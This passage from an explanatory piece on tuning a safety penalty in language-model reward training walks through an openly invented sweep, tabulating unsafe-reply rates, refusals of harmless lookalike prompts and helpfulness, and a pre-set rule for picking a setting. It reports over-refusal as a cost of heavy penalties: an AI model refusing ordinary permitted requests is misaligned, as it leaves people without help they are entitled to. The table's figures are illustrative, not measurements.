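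Readers can infer little about the reward from these results. A hard penalty, a weighted sum or a different mix of training prompts could each produce the same pair of rates, and classifiers outside the model can change both. Yuan and colleagues described the multiplied reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, but a later model's low refusal rate does not show that OpenAI kept that reward, let alone that it caused the improvement.

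### An invented sweep

Suppose the spread S is 1.25 points and β is the same in every run. The developer trains three models at each setting, each with a different random seed, and tests every model on 3,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. All results in the table are invented, including which scheme does better. Unsafe shares are for the worst seed, and the other columns are averages.

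| Setting | Flagged by training classifier | Unsafe, outside judge | Lookalikes refused | Helpfulness wins against C = 0, both safe | Safe pairs in original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 26.0% | 31.0% | 2.1% | – | 84% |
| C = 2S | 9.0% | 12.0% | 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| C = 4S | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 50% | 83% |
| C = 8S | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 49% | 81% |
| C = 16S | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 44% | 72% |
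| C = 32S | 0.0% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 37% | 61% |
| Soft, weight 7 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 50% | 80% |
| Soft, weight 14 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 46% | 74% |
| Soft, weight 28 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 15.0% | 41% | 66% |

Before looking at the results, the developer fixed a rule for choosing the penalty setting. The upper limit on the unsafe share must be below 1% in every seed, and the ranking of safe pairs must stay within 5 points of the run at C = 0. Among the settings that pass, the developer chooses the one with the fewest refusals.

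Only C = 8S passes. Its worst seed gave 18 unsafe replies to 3,000 prompts, so the upper limit on its unsafe reply rate is 0.9%. With the same rate on only 1,000 prompts, the limit would have been 1.2%, and the setting would have failed for lack of data.

Doubling the penalty from C = 8S to 16S removes almost no more unsafe replies, because the training classifier misses the ones that remain. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and 1,000 are harmless lookalikes (requests that resemble harmful ones), the larger penalty would prevent about 0.1 unsafe replies and add 46 refusals. The soft score at weight 14 is as safe as C = 8S but refuses more lookalikes and changes the ranking more.

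The developer would therefore provisionally choose C = 8S, or 10 points. The unsafe share fell steeply between 4S and 8S, so a run at 6S is worth trying because it might pass with fewer refusals. The developer should then test the better of the two settings on new prompts and with two more seeds before anyone relies on it.
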